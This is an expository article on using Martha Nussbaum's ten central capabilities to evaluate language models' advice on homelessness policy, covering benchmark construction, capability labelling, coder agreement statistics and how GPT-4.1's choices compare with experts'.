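# Evaluating AI-Generated Policy with Nussbaum's List of Human Capabilities

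## Nussbaum's ten capabilities and why they are applied to AI policy advice

The capability approach is a way of judging social arrangements by what they leave people able to do and be. The economist Amartya Sen proposed it in 1979 as an alternative to judging them by people's income or satisfaction. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum later used it to build a theory of minimal justice, which lists ten "central capabilities" that she believes every society owes each of its members. The United Nations Development Programme draws on the approach to compare countries in its annual Human Development Reports. Researchers have since applied it to artificial intelligence, and recently to the social policy advice given by language models, the programs behind chatbots. *What Would an LLM Do?* (Le Coz, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the main study of this kind, compares the policies that models and human experts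 choose for people without a home.

### Equality of what?

Most people who care about justice want human beings to be equal in some respect, but they disagree about which. *Equality of What?* (Sen, 1979), a lecture at Stanford University, tests three answers on one case. Suppose a disabled man gets half as much satisfaction from any given income as his neighbour does. A utilitarian, who wants to maximise total satisfaction, will give him less money than his neighbour because he gets less satisfaction from it. Someone who wants everyone's total satisfaction to be equal will give him more, but only while he is unhappy. If he is cheerful by temperament, or because he expects a reward in an afterlife, he will get nothing extra. John Rawls measured advantage by "primary goods" such as rights, income and the social bases of self-respect. By that measure, the man is no worse off than others because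 he has the same goods.

Sen argued that all three answers fail to account for the man's inability to get about. Sen coined the term "basic capabilities" for the ability to do such elementary things as move around, meet one's nutritional needs, have clothing and shelter, and take part in the life of the community. The argument can persuade only readers who share Sen's intuition that the man still has a claim to help even though he is contented. Sen also granted that combining several capabilities into one index is a serious problem, and that any weighting will depend on the culture.

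### From a bicycle to a set of possible lives

*Poor, Relatively Speaking* (Sen, 1983) illustrates the idea with a bicycle. The bicycle is a commodity with a useful characteristic, transport. The ability to move about that it gives someone who can ride it is a capability. Actually riding to work is a functioning, the term for something a person does or is. Any pleasure from the ride is utility. Sen identified the standard of living with the capability rather than with ownership or pleasure, because a person who cannot ride may own a bicycle and go nowhere, and a cheerful person may be happy without moving at all.

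Writers on the capability approach use the term "conversion factors" for the conditions that determine how far a resource, such as a bicycle, becomes a capability. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, sort these into personal factors (strength, balance, having learned to ride), social factors (such as a norm against women cycling) and environmental factors (such as climate and geography). They borrow an example from the philosopher Ilse Oosterlaken, in which a bicycle is very useful to someone in the Netherlands, where there are cycle paths, but of little use to someone in a desert. Similarly, a rent voucher from the city gives a family a resource but no capability if no landlord will accept it.

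London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, put this into notation, building on Sen's, in order to define when an AI system really assists somebody. Take a person $i$. Let $\mathcal{X}_i$ be all the bundles of resources $x$ that she could get hold of, including what her money could buy. Let $c_i$ be her personal characteristics and $s_i$ the conditions of her society, which cover roads and libraries as well as social norms. A "pattern of use" $f$, from the set $F$ of those open to her, turns resources into a combination of functionings, $b = f(x; s_i, c_i)$. With $B_i$ for all the combinations that could matter to some plausible life plan of hers, the combinations within her reach are

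$$Q_i = \{\, b \in B_i : b = f(x; s_i, c_i) \ \text{for some } f \in F \text{ and some } x \in \mathcal{X}_i \,\}.$$

London and Heidari call $Q_i$ the person's freedom; Sen's term is capability. She can choose $f$ and $x$. She cannot change $c_i$ or $s_i$ at the moment of choosing, though over the years she may learn a skill or move to another town. The voucher adds to $\mathcal{X}_i$, but if $s_i$ contains no willing landlord, no way of using the voucher will get her a tenancy, and the set of homes she can rent stays the same. A law that stopped landlords from refusing voucher holders would change $s_i$ instead, and could enlarge $Q_i$ without the city issuing more vouchers.

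Because the formula includes $s_i$, the same capability can require very different amounts of goods in different places. Sen took an example from Adam Smith, who observed that in eighteenth-century England even the poorest respectable person needed leather shoes to appear in public without shame. The goods needed to avoid shame differ between poor and rich countries, and they tend to increase with the wealth of a person's neighbours. Comparing homelessness policies across cities therefore requires more than comparing budgets or beds.

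The formula also separates what a person has chosen from what she could have chosen. Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, repeats Sen's example of a fasting person and a starving person, who have the same nutritional functioning even though the fasting person could eat. In the notation, they share the same nutritional entry in $b$ but differ in $Q_i$.

### The list

Sen used capabilities mainly to compare how well people's lives go, and he has declined to settle on a fixed list of them. Nussbaum wants to say what a government owes its people, and she thinks this requires a list. Some freedoms are trivial and some are bad (her examples include the freedom to ride a motorcycle without a helmet and the freedom of industry to pollute the environment), so the goal cannot simply be more freedom. She picks out the freedoms so central that a life without them is not worthy of human dignity.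 She admits that dignity is a vague notion and does not derive the list from it alone, so each item needs an argument about how it relates to the others.

The table's middle column condenses Nussbaum's wording. The right-hand column applies her list to homelessness, though she did not write it with that case in mind.

| Central capability | What it covers | For someone without a home |
|---|---|---|
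| Life | Living to the end of a human life of normal length | Surviving a winter night outdoors |
| Bodily health | Good health, adequate food, adequate shelter | A dry bed, and somewhere to recover after leaving hospital |
| Bodily integrity | Moving freely; safety from assault; choice in sex and reproduction | Sleeping without fear of attack |
| Senses, imagination and thought | Education, free expression, worship, pleasurable experience | A quiet place to read; the same school for a child after a change of shelter |
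| Emotions | Attachments to people and things; a life not blighted by fear | Staying with a partner or child when a shelter would split them up |
| Practical reason | Forming a view of the good and planning one's own life | Planning further ahead than tonight's bed |
| Affiliation | Living with others; being treated as a person of equal worth | Friends and neighbours; walking into a library without being treated as a nuisance |
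| Other species | Living in relation to animals, plants and nature | Keeping a dog that a shelter will not admit |
| Play | Laughing, playing, recreation | An afternoon that is neither a queue nor an appointment |
| Control over one's environment | Political participation; property, and work on equal terms | Applying for a job without an address; belongings that no street clearance can take |

Nussbaum mentions shelter in her list only under bodily health, but losing a home damages nearly every other capability too. This is what Le Coz and colleagues mean when they call homelessness a deprivation of central capabilities, and why they think homelessness policy should do more than redistribute material goods.

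The list is a proposal that Nussbaum (2003) calls open-ended and says she has altered over the years. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, she keeps the items abstract so that citizens, legislatures and courts can fill them in differently from country to country. She also insists that a right on paper does not count as a capability. Women in many nations, for example, have a nominal right to take part in politics but face violence if they leave the house. She holds that governments owe people combined capabilities, which consist of a developed ability in the person (an internal capability) and outside conditions that let the person use it. A job course for people in shelters may build the internal capability well, but the combined capability is still missing if employers reject every application that gives a shelter as its address.

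### The threshold, and what may not replace what

For Nussbaum, a decent political order must bring every citizen up to a threshold, an "ample" minimum, in all ten capabilities. A person below it suffers an injustice. Her theory doesn't cover how a society should treat inequalities among people who are all above it. For a few capabilities, people have enough only if they have equal shares, since giving someone half a vote would be an insult whatever else they received. By contrast, she thinks decent, ample housing may be sufficient, and she doubts that dignity requires everyone to have the same kind.

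Nussbaum largely leaves it to each nation to decide exactly where the threshold lies, advising that it be demanding but not utopian. Ratti and Graves remark that it is not clear what the threshold is, which is a real gap for anyone who wants to score policies. An evaluator can use the list to establish that a night shelter concerns bodily health, but not to decide whether a mat on a church floor provides enough of it.

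The ten capabilities also differ in kind, so a government cannot make up for a lack of one with more of another, or with money. A society that neglects one capability to promote the rest has, in Nussbaum's words, "shortchanged its citizens". When a government cannot provide two of them together, the choice between them is tragic, and either option wrongs somebody.

London and Heidari's notation makes this claim precise. Rate a person's access to each central capability with a number, so that ten numbers describe her position. Let $r(b)$ be the ten ratings that go with a combination of functionings $b$, and let $\theta_i$ be the ten minimum levels. Her "real freedom" is the part of $Q_i$ that clears every minimum:

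$$Q_i^* = \{\, b \in Q_i : r(b) \succeq \theta_i \,\}.$$

Each capability is compared with its own minimum, so extra safety cannot make up for too little affiliation. Every person has a claim that $Q_i^*$ should not be empty, and an AI system or anyone else who empties it does a serious wrong. A single $b$ has to meet all ten minimums. For example, a couple may be able to either sleep in separate shelters or stay together in a car. Each of them can have a safe bed or the other's company, but if no third option offers both, $Q_i^*$ is empty for each of them. Checking the capabilities one at a time would miss this.

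The model departs from Nussbaum on two points. London and Heidari let $\theta_i$ vary only with personal characteristics, to allow for disabilities so profound that some minimum is unattainable. Nussbaum keeps the goal the same for people with cognitive disabilities and allows a guardian or other surrogate to exercise some of the opportunities for them. London and Heidari otherwise treat $\theta_i$ as universal, while Nussbaum lets nations set the level, within limits. London and Heidari offer the model as a common vocabulary for ethicists and engineers, and state that they do not intend anyone to turn it into software that checks compliance automatically.

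The threshold guarantees an opportunity. Nussbaum holds that governments should promote capabilities and leave functionings to the person, with exceptions for children, whom a state may require to attend school, and for respectful treatment, which it may not make optional. When a man turns down a shelter place, the test is therefore whether he had a real alternative to the street that he could have accepted without giving up his dog, his partner or his safety. His refusal does not show that the policy failed or that someone should force him inside. How long the offer lasts also matters. Nussbaum takes the idea of capability security from the political philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner De-Shalit, which is that people need to be able to count on having a capability in the future. A bed that a person must queue for again each evening provides much less of this security than a lease.

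### Practical reason and affiliation

Nussbaum calls two of the ten capabilities, practical reason and affiliation, "architectonic", meaning that they organise and pervade the other eight. People who are well fed but have no say in their own health and nutrition are, she writes, "being taken care of the way we take care of infants". Affiliation also matters to the other capabilities, so medical care that ignores a patient's privacy is inadequate, and so is a job offer that ignores how people at the workplace treat one another.

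These two capabilities are goods that a government can provide separately, but they also bear on how it provides everything else. A shelter can keep its residents warm and healthy while its staff decide when they sleep, whom they may see and where they go next. Another can offer the same beds and food but let residents help write the rules. Both serve bodily health, but on Nussbaum's account only the second does so in a way that fits human dignity. This is a problem for any method that files a policy under a single heading, because a one-paragraph description of either shelter may not show the difference.

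### Why accuracy is not enough

A large language model is a computer program trained on an enormous body of text to predict how a text continues, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare models. Most benchmarks have an answer key, and a model's score is its accuracy, the share of its answers that match the key.

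Le Coz and colleagues say their study meets a need expressed by government officials, specialists and non-profits, who often have to make decisions with little time or data. Experts and non-profits working on homelessness in Barcelona, Johannesburg, Macau and South Bend, Indiana, requested the work and collaborated on it, and the researchers report that its findings are informing policy discussions in all four places. These accounts are first-hand evidence of demand, but they come from the people who built the tool and don't show how many ministries or charities already let a model draft or choose a policy. The researchers also warn that models can state falsehoods fluently and amplify prejudice, and that their reasoning is hard to audit.

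An accuracy score addresses the first of these dangers, but it helps much less in judging a choice between policies, where there is no agreed correct answer. For example, a charity might be able to pay either for forty dormitory beds this winter or for mediators who keep fifteen families from eviction. A model could get the costs, the law and the local statistics right and still recommend the beds, in this case and in every similar one. The score would not show that its advice favours immediate survival over keeping households together, and a model with the opposite tendency could have the same score.

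Accuracy can also hide a problem when a system predicts the wrong thing. Ratti and Graves discuss a widely used American algorithm for predicting health risk, which Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019. The algorithm did not use race and looked well calibrated across racial groups, yet it rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients. It used health care spending as a proxy for health risk, but spending tracks need only among people who can get care, which depends on insurance, a steady income and where they live. In capability terms, the designers had assumed that everyone had the same conversion factors.

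From cases like this, Ratti and Graves derive a method for auditing AI systems. The auditor asks which central capability a system should expand, which conversion factors people must already have to benefit, and how the data and the design deal with people who lack them. In their example, an imagined company delivers meals to patients with diabetes and uses an AI tool to select the patients. If the designers assume that everyone has a freezer and a microwave oven, the programme may fail people who are homeless or insecurely housed. The method is a proposal, and an imagined example cannot show how well it would work in a real company. The example does show that the method can yield questions specific enough to put to an engineer. Ratti and Graves find that general principles such as autonomy or justice lack this specificity.

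London and Heidari, too, are concerned with what an AI system does to the person it serves or classifies. Policy advice affects people less directly. A model recommends a policy, an agency adopts it, and the policy changes the resources and surroundings of people who may never have heard of the model. The capabilities at stake are those the recommended policy would protect or neglect, and an evaluator can look for them in the recommendation itself. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (Ratti, 2025) describes a kind of work that judges the outputs and goals of AI systems by moral commitments from outside the field, largely without examining how the systems work. Judging policy advice by Nussbaum's list fits that description. An evaluator can apply the list to any model that answers questions, even one whose developer discloses nothing about it, but the answers alone will not show why the model recommends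 what it does.

Le Coz and colleagues believe they are the first to apply the capability approach to generative AI in social policy. They built a benchmark of 170 dilemmas about homelessness in which each policy option is labelled with the capabilities it would restore. Adding up the labels on the options a model chooses shows which of the ten capabilities it tends to favour.

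## Labelling policy options with capabilities

A person or program reads a paragraph about each policy and labels the policy with the one of Nussbaum's ten capabilities it mainly restores or protects. Counting the labels on the policies a model chooses is informative only if the labels fit the policies.

### How Le Coz and colleagues built the benchmark

The benchmark has 40 scenarios for each of Barcelona, Johannesburg, South Bend and Macau. Another 10 name no city, so that researchers can see how much the local setting affects a choice. In every scenario, a non-profit faces a dilemma, such as whether to prioritise medical outreach or job training, and has four options. The 170 scenarios therefore give 680 options to label.

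Each scenario is a small structured file with four fields. "Scenario" holds a title. "Context" holds at least 80 words of background on local people, politics, money and history. "Policy_Options" holds the four proposals, each at least 35 words long. "Main_capability_restoration" lists the capabilities that each proposal targets. The basic prompt that Le Coz and colleagues print gives a model the title, context and proposals but not the labels, so the model cannot simply pick the capability with the most appealing name.

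The researchers wrote a seed scenario for Barcelona by hand, with advice from experts on homelessness, and used it as a template. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which is also one of the models under test, wrote the others. The researchers instructed it to act as a public policy expert and "think like a local expert who has studied homelessness for many years". The dilemmas had to be drawn from documented situations or plausible fiction, without unlikely events such as large-scale violence in a city with little crime. GPT-4.1 also proposed a label for each option it wrote by naming the main capability that the option would restore.

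Le Coz and colleagues then removed repetitive scenarios, corrected factual errors and checked the language for stereotypes. Experts from Barcelona, Johannesburg and South Bend later read a sample of the scenarios to rank the policies, not to check the labels.

There is some evidence that models write poorly about lives far from their training data. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi et al., 2026) tested advice to people who hold rights on paper that they cannot use in practice. The researchers first had two models write the requests for help, but the models named the hidden obstacle outright, buried it too deeply for a local reader to find, or described the situation as a Western observer would. The researchers then wrote all 400 requests themselves. A policy dilemma has no hidden obstacle, so only the outsider's viewpoint is a concern for the homelessness benchmark. If GPT-4.1 left out the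 option that people in Johannesburg actually argue about, labelling the other four carefully would not fix the omission.

The labelling rule is to identify an option's core goal and map it to a capability. Le Coz and colleagues' examples of core goals are protecting life and physical health, fostering social belonging, and supporting practical agency. An option can have more than one label, since "life and physical health" covers two of Nussbaum's ten capabilities. In one Johannesburg scenario, a supervised site for drug use is labelled with life and bodily health, and a surge in policing is labelled with bodily integrity.

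The researchers also checked that no capability appeared much more often than the others. If each option had one label and the labels were perfectly balanced, each capability would have 68 options. A real city's list of homelessness policies would surely contain far more about health than about play or other species. The balance gives every capability a fair chance of being chosen, but it also encourages GPT-4.1, which wrote the options, to build them around capabilities that rarely drive housing policy.

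### Four ways to spend 24 million euros

Le Coz and colleagues print the first Barcelona scenario in full but without its labels, so the labels discussed here are illustrative. They come from applying the core-goal rule and Nussbaum's wording to the printed text, not from the paper.

Barcelona has received 24 million euros of EU recovery money for "urgent housing innovation". A non-profit must recommend one use for it before City Hall freezes the funds. People living near Plaça de les Glòries fear that another block of temporary housing will speed up gentrification and destroy their community gardens.

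One option is to spend the whole sum on 92 container homes beside the square, each with 30 square metres, a private bathroom and a kitchenette. Social workers would support the residents for up to five years, and rough sleepers with chronic illnesses would have priority. The illustrative label is bodily health, because people who are ill would be housed first and Nussbaum lists adequate shelter under that heading. Another careful reader could choose life. *Psychometric properties of the measure of achieved capabilities in homeless services* (Greenwood, O’Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2023) cites death rates among homeless people two to five times higher than average, and people who are already ill are most at risk from another winter outside. The description also mentions residents' safety, which is a reason to consider bodily integrity.

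Another option follows Housing First, a model in which people move straight into ordinary homes of their own and receive support there, without first working their way up through shelters. Two thirds of the money would buy existing flats in nearby municipalities, and the rest would guarantee rents to reassure private landlords. The option is labelled control over one's environment because tenants would sign standard leases and have normal tenancy rights, which the description contrasts with living in temporary structures. Affiliation would fit nearly as well, since the plan would also place tenants in mainstream neighbourhoods. A reader who knows Housing First well might prefer practical reason, because Greenwood and colleagues describe the model as led by its clients, who choose their housing and the order and intensity of their support.

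The city could instead offer 600 temporary rent vouchers with job coaching to lift recipients above the poverty line within two years. Nussbaum lists the right to seek employment under control over one's environment, so this option gets that label too. The benchmark could support a different label, because Le Coz and colleagues give skills training and participatory governance as examples of policies that restore practical reason. But Nussbaum puts both seeking work and taking part in political choices under control over one's environment. Anyone who uses the benchmark to say who favours practical reason needs to know whether the labels follow Nussbaum's usage or that of Le Coz and colleagues.

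The last option is a community land trust that would buy the disputed plots and let residents run them, with 50 permanent cooperative flats, urban farms and cultural studios. The label is again control over one's environment, because the money buys land for a trust that residents lead. But the gardens and their pollinators most distinguish this option from the others, and a reader could reasonably choose other species as the label. The arts therapy workshops also relate to emotions and to senses, imagination and thought. The core-goal rule does not specify whether to label an option by what most of the money buys or by what makes it distinctive.

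These disagreements would change the result. Under the illustrative labels, a model that recommends vouchers and one that recommends the land trust both appear to favour control over one's environment. If the other reader labelled the four options life, affiliation, practical reason and other species, the same two models would appear to have different priorities, although neither reader would have misread the text.

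### What a label leaves out

Three of the four options share an illustrative label but differ greatly in how many people they would help and for how long. The cost column divides the whole 24 million euros by the number of homes or vouchers, so each figure includes the cost of any support, land or studios in that option.

| Option | Illustrative label | Homes or vouchers | Euros for each | Duration |
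|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container homes | Bodily health | 92 | About 261,000 | Support for up to five years |
| Housing First flats | Control over one's environment | Not stated | Unknown | Permanent placements |
| Vouchers and coaching | Control over one's environment | 600 | At most 40,000 | Temporary; results expected within two years |
| Community land trust | Control over one's environment | 50 | 480,000 | Permanent |

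Even these figures are unreliable, because the planners spend part of the money on the 92 container homes in the background paragraph but all of it in the option itself.

The label also doesn't show how much each person benefits. A container home moves someone from the street to a private room with a lockable door. The vouchers are "pegged to 40 % of median rent". If that is their value, a tenant in a typical flat must pay the other 60 per cent, which someone without earnings cannot do. Nussbaum's test is whether a person reaches the threshold, but the label would be the same for a recipient who reached it and one who fell far short.

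A label also doesn't show how likely the benefit is. The voucher plan depends on private landlords being able to house more tenants without raising rents. If rents rise, some of the public money will go to landlords, but the option will keep the same label.

Some options promote a capability directly and others through a chain of effects. Coaching may lead to a job, the job to a lease and the lease to better sleep, but each step can fail. Wolff and De-Shalit call a functioning "fertile" if it tends to bring others with it, and a disadvantage "corrosive" if it tends to spread. *A Social Justice Approach to Assistive Technology and Well-Being*, a study of people with visual disabilities, shows how to code for both. The researchers sorted interviews by Nussbaum's capabilities, then went through them again to identify fertile functionings and corrosive disadvantages, such as stigma and precarious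 income. Simulations also assign numerical weights to the links between actions and their effects.

A label that names the capability an option restores also leaves out any capabilities it damages. The container homes could take away the neighbours' gardens and would still be labelled bodily health. The policing surge in Johannesburg is a more serious case. Its printed label, bodily integrity, refers to public order. But for Nussbaum, bodily integrity includes moving freely from place to place. Officers clearing an open-air drug scene may well drive away people who have nowhere else to go, so one group could lose bodily integrity while another gains it.

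Finally, a label cannot show whether a policy offers people an opportunity, as Nussbaum asks of governments, or imposes a functioning on them. A compulsory treatment order and a walk-in clinic could both be labelled "bodily health".

### Why the "main" capability is partly a convention

A rule based on one main capability is hard to apply to housing. *Negotiating precarity* (Jansen-van Vuuren, Krupa and colleagues, 2026), a study of young adults in Canadian social housing, quotes a description of what a home makes possible: rest, washing, storing belongings, relationships, creativity, work, leisure and, through belonging to a community, political participation. These cover most of Nussbaum's list.

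Researchers place housing under different capabilities on Nussbaum's list. Greenwood and colleagues worked with users of homeless services to develop a questionnaire with 54 statements sorted under the ten capabilities. It puts access to independent housing under control over one's environment, feeling safe where one lives under bodily integrity (which it calls bodily autonomy), feeling more secure at home under emotions, and taking care of household responsibilities under practical reason. The Swedish survey *Towards capability-adjusted life years in public health and social welfare* links housing to control over one's environment, although Nussbaum mentions shelter under bodily health. Each of these choices is defensible, but they separate aspects of a home that a single policy would usually deliver together.

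When Greenwood and colleagues analysed the answers statistically, they found four clusters rather than ten: community integration, optimism, safety and self-determination. Answers about enjoying nature, for instance, clustered with answers about getting to know the neighbours. This suggests that some capabilities on Nussbaum's list will be hard to tell apart in evidence about homeless services. It doesn't show that the list is wrong, though. Two capabilities can rise together in people who leave the street and still be distinct, because a person could later lose one and keep the other.

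*HearsayBench*, which uses conversion factors rather than capabilities as labels, labels a scenario with several obstacles by the one "whose removal would most quickly restore the person's freedom". A similar rule for policies would label each option with the capability it restores soonest. The vouchers in Barcelona would then probably be labelled bodily health, since a recipient would have housing before a job, whereas the core-goal rule leads to employment and so to control over one's environment. The core-goal rule makes the coder depend on how the option's writer describes its purpose, but forecasting which capability would be restored first takes more knowledge and leaves more room for error.

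### How well coders agree

If labels depend on judgement, a researcher can at least measure how often two people, working separately, give the same text the same label. The raw share of matches is misleading because some matches occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed share of matches and $p_e$ for the share expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

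so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to such measures, warns that uneven use of the labels affects them. The effect can be large. If two coders spread ten labels evenly and match on 90 per cent of options, $p_e$ is 0.1 and kappa is 0.89. In *HearsayBench*, 341 of the 398 labelled scenarios fall under social factors, 45 under environmental and 12 under personal ones. Two coders who used the labels in those proportions would match about 75 per cent of the time by chance, so the same 90 per cent would give a kappa of only 0.60.

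Le Coz and colleagues report no agreement figure for their capability labels, and Iranmanesh and colleagues report none for their conversion factors. Iranmanesh and colleagues did measure agreement elsewhere in their study, with a kappa of 0.74 for whether local readers could work out the hidden situation and 0.81 between their automated judge and human annotators.

An agreement coefficient for Nussbaum's ten categories is hard to find in other fields as well. Williams and Wen (2021), in *Human Capabilities as Guiding Lights for the Field of AI-HRI*, sorted 17 papers on human–robot interaction by her list. They allowed several labels per paper and counted indirect links the same as direct ones. They admit that their decisions were subjective and give no agreement figure. Their results also show why coders need the full text of the list. They put four papers about sparing people pain under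 senses, imagination and thought, which is correct because Nussbaum mentions avoiding "non-beneficial pain" there. Someone working from the headings alone would have chosen bodily health. In the study of visual disabilities, the researchers discussed their disagreements until they reached consensus, which gives one agreed set of codes but does not by itself measure how much the coders disagreed at the start.

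The closest available measure of agreement between raters is encouraging, but it comes from a different task. In *Wellbeing as Capability*, a study of adolescents and young adults with hearing loss, two raters coded eight randomly chosen interviews and reached a reliability of 0.81. Their categories were resources, conversion factors, functionings and interests. These are probably easier to tell apart than Nussbaum's capabilities, where a friendship could belong under affiliation or emotions.

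Research on a different kind of text suggests that people agree less when they have to make finer distinctions. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), people marked sentences that express an evaluation and then labelled the type of evaluation. They agreed much less about the type than about which sentences expressed an evaluation. For one type, appreciation, agreement ranged from -0.02 to 0.45 depending on the subject of the text, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 means chance agreement. Similarly, two people might readily agree that a land trust would help its residents but disagree about which capability it serves.

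A language model could label all 680 options in minutes, and researchers already map sets of several hundred texts to the list. *CARE* (Zhong, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), for example, maps 369 questions about reproductive health. The model's labels would still need a human comparison, because if GPT-4.1 labels an option it wrote around a particular capability, it may choose that capability even when a human reading the finished text would choose another.

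### Labelling a recommendation in a model's own words

Outside a benchmark, models write free text instead of choosing from four prepared options, and they often include several measures in one paragraph. Suppose a model advises a charity to open a disused gym as a 60-bed shelter from December to March, admit dogs, and hire two advisers to help residents apply for permanent flats. An evaluator could label this advice in seven steps.

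1. **Split the advice into separate actions.** There are three here: the beds, the rule on dogs and the advisers.
2. **Write down who becomes able to do what, using only the text.** Sixty people become able to sleep indoors for four months. Dog owners become able to come in without giving up their dogs. Residents become able to apply for flats with help. The sentence about flats has to stop at applying, because the advice does not establish that any flats are free.
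3. **Compare each sentence with Nussbaum's full wording.** The beds go under bodily health and the rule on dogs under other species. The advisers go under control over one's environment, with practical reason as a rival that the evaluator should note.
4. **Pick a main label by a rule fixed in advance, and keep the others.** By core goal, the main label is bodily health. An evaluator who discards the rest loses the dogs, which for some people will decide whether they come in at all.
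5. **Add what the label leaves out.** This means the number of people, the duration, the likelihood, whether the effect is direct, and whose capabilities might suffer. Where the advice gives no information, "not stated" is the right entry. A model that never mentions duration has a weakness worth knowing about.
6. **Have a second person repeat steps 1 to 5 independently.** Neither coder should know which model or person wrote the advice. They should calculate agreement for each capability separately, before they discuss anything, because good agreement on life can conceal poor agreement on practical reason. James also recommends confidence intervals and a look at which labels the coders confuse.
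7. **Count the results under each coder's original labels.** If a model favours bodily health on one coder's labels and affiliation on the other's, the evaluator has learned about the coding and cannot yet say what the model favours.

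## Comparing the choices of models and experts

An evaluator can count capability labels only after someone has chosen between the options. Le Coz and colleagues gave their scenarios to six language models, and nearly a quarter of the scenarios to experts on homelessness, then measured how often they made the same choices. Most comparisons with experts use ten scenarios, so much of the agreement could be due to chance.

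### The tasks, the models and the experts

In the top-choice task, a judge picks the policy that the non-profit should recommend. In the ranking task, the judge orders all four policies from most to least preferred. The models received a separate prompt for each task. The experts only ranked, so an expert's top choice is the policy they ranked first.

The models ranged in size from IBM's Granite 3.1, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with an estimated 1.8 trillion. The other four were GPT-4.1 Mini, Mixtral 8x7B, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3.

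Le Coz and colleagues print a short prompt that instructs the model to act as an expert policymaker, study the scenario, and reply with the number of its preferred option and a brief justification. For the ranking task, only the main instruction changes. But the methods text describes a prompt for the two GPT models with four steps that the printed example lacks: summarise the dilemma, identify the capabilities that each policy restores, assess the pros and cons, and give a ranking with a justification. Each step had to stay under 150 characters.

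The discrepancy matters because GPT-4.1 is the model that the paper compares most closely with the experts. If it listed the capabilities before choosing, its answers show what it recommends when told to consider capabilities, and a charity that only asked for advice might get a different answer. Le Coz and colleagues describe no such step in the experts' instructions. The longer prompt could also make the two GPT models' choices more alike.

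The experts are practitioners or scholars who work closely with local non-profits. Barcelona, Johannesburg and South Bend have two each, and Macau has none. Each expert ranked 10 of the 40 scenarios for their own city, and the paper compares three experts on the 10 universal scenarios, which name no city. Le Coz and colleagues told the experts that there was no single correct answer and to draw on their ethical views and their knowledge of the subject and the place.

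### Two measures of agreement

Top-choice agreement is the share of scenarios in which two judges put the same option first. A judge who picks one of four options at random will match another judge 25 per cent of the time.

Kendall's tau compares whole rankings by looking at every pair of options. A pair is concordant if both judges put the same one of the two higher, and discordant if they do not. For $n$ options,

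$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant pairs} - \text{discordant pairs}}{n(n-1)/2},$$

so four options give six pairs. Suppose that in the Barcelona scenario a model ranks the container homes first, then Housing First, the vouchers and the land trust. An expert also puts the container homes first, but follows them with the land trust, the vouchers and Housing First. The three pairs that include the container homes are concordant. The other three are discordant, because the expert has reversed the order of the remaining options. Tau is therefore (3 − 3)/6 = 0, even though both judges would recommend the same policy. If the expert had instead copied the model's ranking but swapped the first two options, tau would be (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67, and the two would recommend different policies.

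The two measures are nevertheless linked. When two judges share a top choice, they agree on the order of at least three of the six pairs of options, so tau cannot be negative. If they order the other three options at random, tau averages 0.5. When their top choices differ and everything else is random, tau averages −0.17.

### Models compared with one another

Le Coz and colleagues compared the models on all 160 scenarios set in a named city. Apart from Granite 3.1, the models put the same option first in roughly 70 to 80 per cent of scenarios. The average tau between pairs of models ranged from 0.31 to 0.65.

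The models clearly favour many of the same policies, and with 160 scenarios, chance is not a plausible explanation. The margin of error on a share of 75 per cent is about 7 percentage points either way, and the average tau of 160 pairs of random rankings would rarely be more than 0.08 from zero. But the models may agree on little beyond their top choices. If two models shared 75 per cent of their top choices and ordered the other options at random, their average tau would be 0.33, close to the bottom of the observed range.

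The overlap between models' choices means that a charity gains little by asking a second model for another opinion. Models trained on similar text can share a mistaken preference. The overlap may also come from the benchmark, because GPT-4.1 wrote nearly all the options and may have described one in each scenario more persuasively than the rest.

### GPT-4.1 compared with the experts

The table gives the top-choice agreement from the revised paper. The last column, calculated from those figures, is the chance that random picking would match the experts at least as often as GPT-4.1 did.

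| Scenarios | GPT-4.1 and experts | Expert and expert | Chance of matching GPT-4.1's figure at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 50% | 50% | 3% |
| Johannesburg | 55% | 50% | 1% |
| South Bend | 50% | 20% | 1% |
| Universal | 20% to 60%, depending on the expert | 33% | 2% for the highest figure alone |

Ten scenarios cannot give a figure of 55 per cent for one expert, so the city percentages must be averages over two. Johannesburg's 55 per cent is 11 matches out of a possible 20. The averaging matters, because five matches in ten with a single expert would be weak evidence. A random picker gets that many or more with probability

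$$\sum_{k=5}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.25^{k}\, 0.75^{10-k} \approx 0.08.$$

Adding a second expert makes it less likely that matches are due to luck, but it helps less than adding ten scenarios would, because the two experts often chose the same option. The last column accounts for this overlap. A random pick has a 1 in 4 chance of matching both experts where they agree and a 1 in 2 chance of matching one of them where they differ.

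Across the three cities, GPT-4.1 matched the experts 31 times out of 60, while random picks would be expected to match 15 times. The difference is more than four standard deviations, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. But the matches may not reflect much shared judgement. If two of the four options in every scenario were plainly weak, judges who picked at random between the other two would agree about half the time.

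The samples are too small to show reliable differences between cities. GPT-4.1 matched the experts only one more time in 20 in Johannesburg than in Barcelona or South Bend. In South Bend, the two experts matched each other 2 times in 10, compared with GPT-4.1's 50 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the experts' figure runs from about 3 to 56 per cent. Across all three cities, the experts matched each other 12 times in 30, or 40 per cent, with an interval of roughly 23 to 59 per cent, which includes GPT-4.1's 52 per cent. The data are therefore compatible with GPT-4.1 agreeing with an expert about as often as another expert does, and cannot establish that it agrees more often.

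Low agreement among people is common in work of this kind. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), raters scored written scenarios about the effects of AI for severity, magnitude and plausibility. Their average reliability was 0.07, where 1 is full agreement. When experts differ this much, a model's score depends heavily on which expert the researchers recruited. On the universal scenarios, GPT-4.1 matched one expert two times in ten and another six times in ten.

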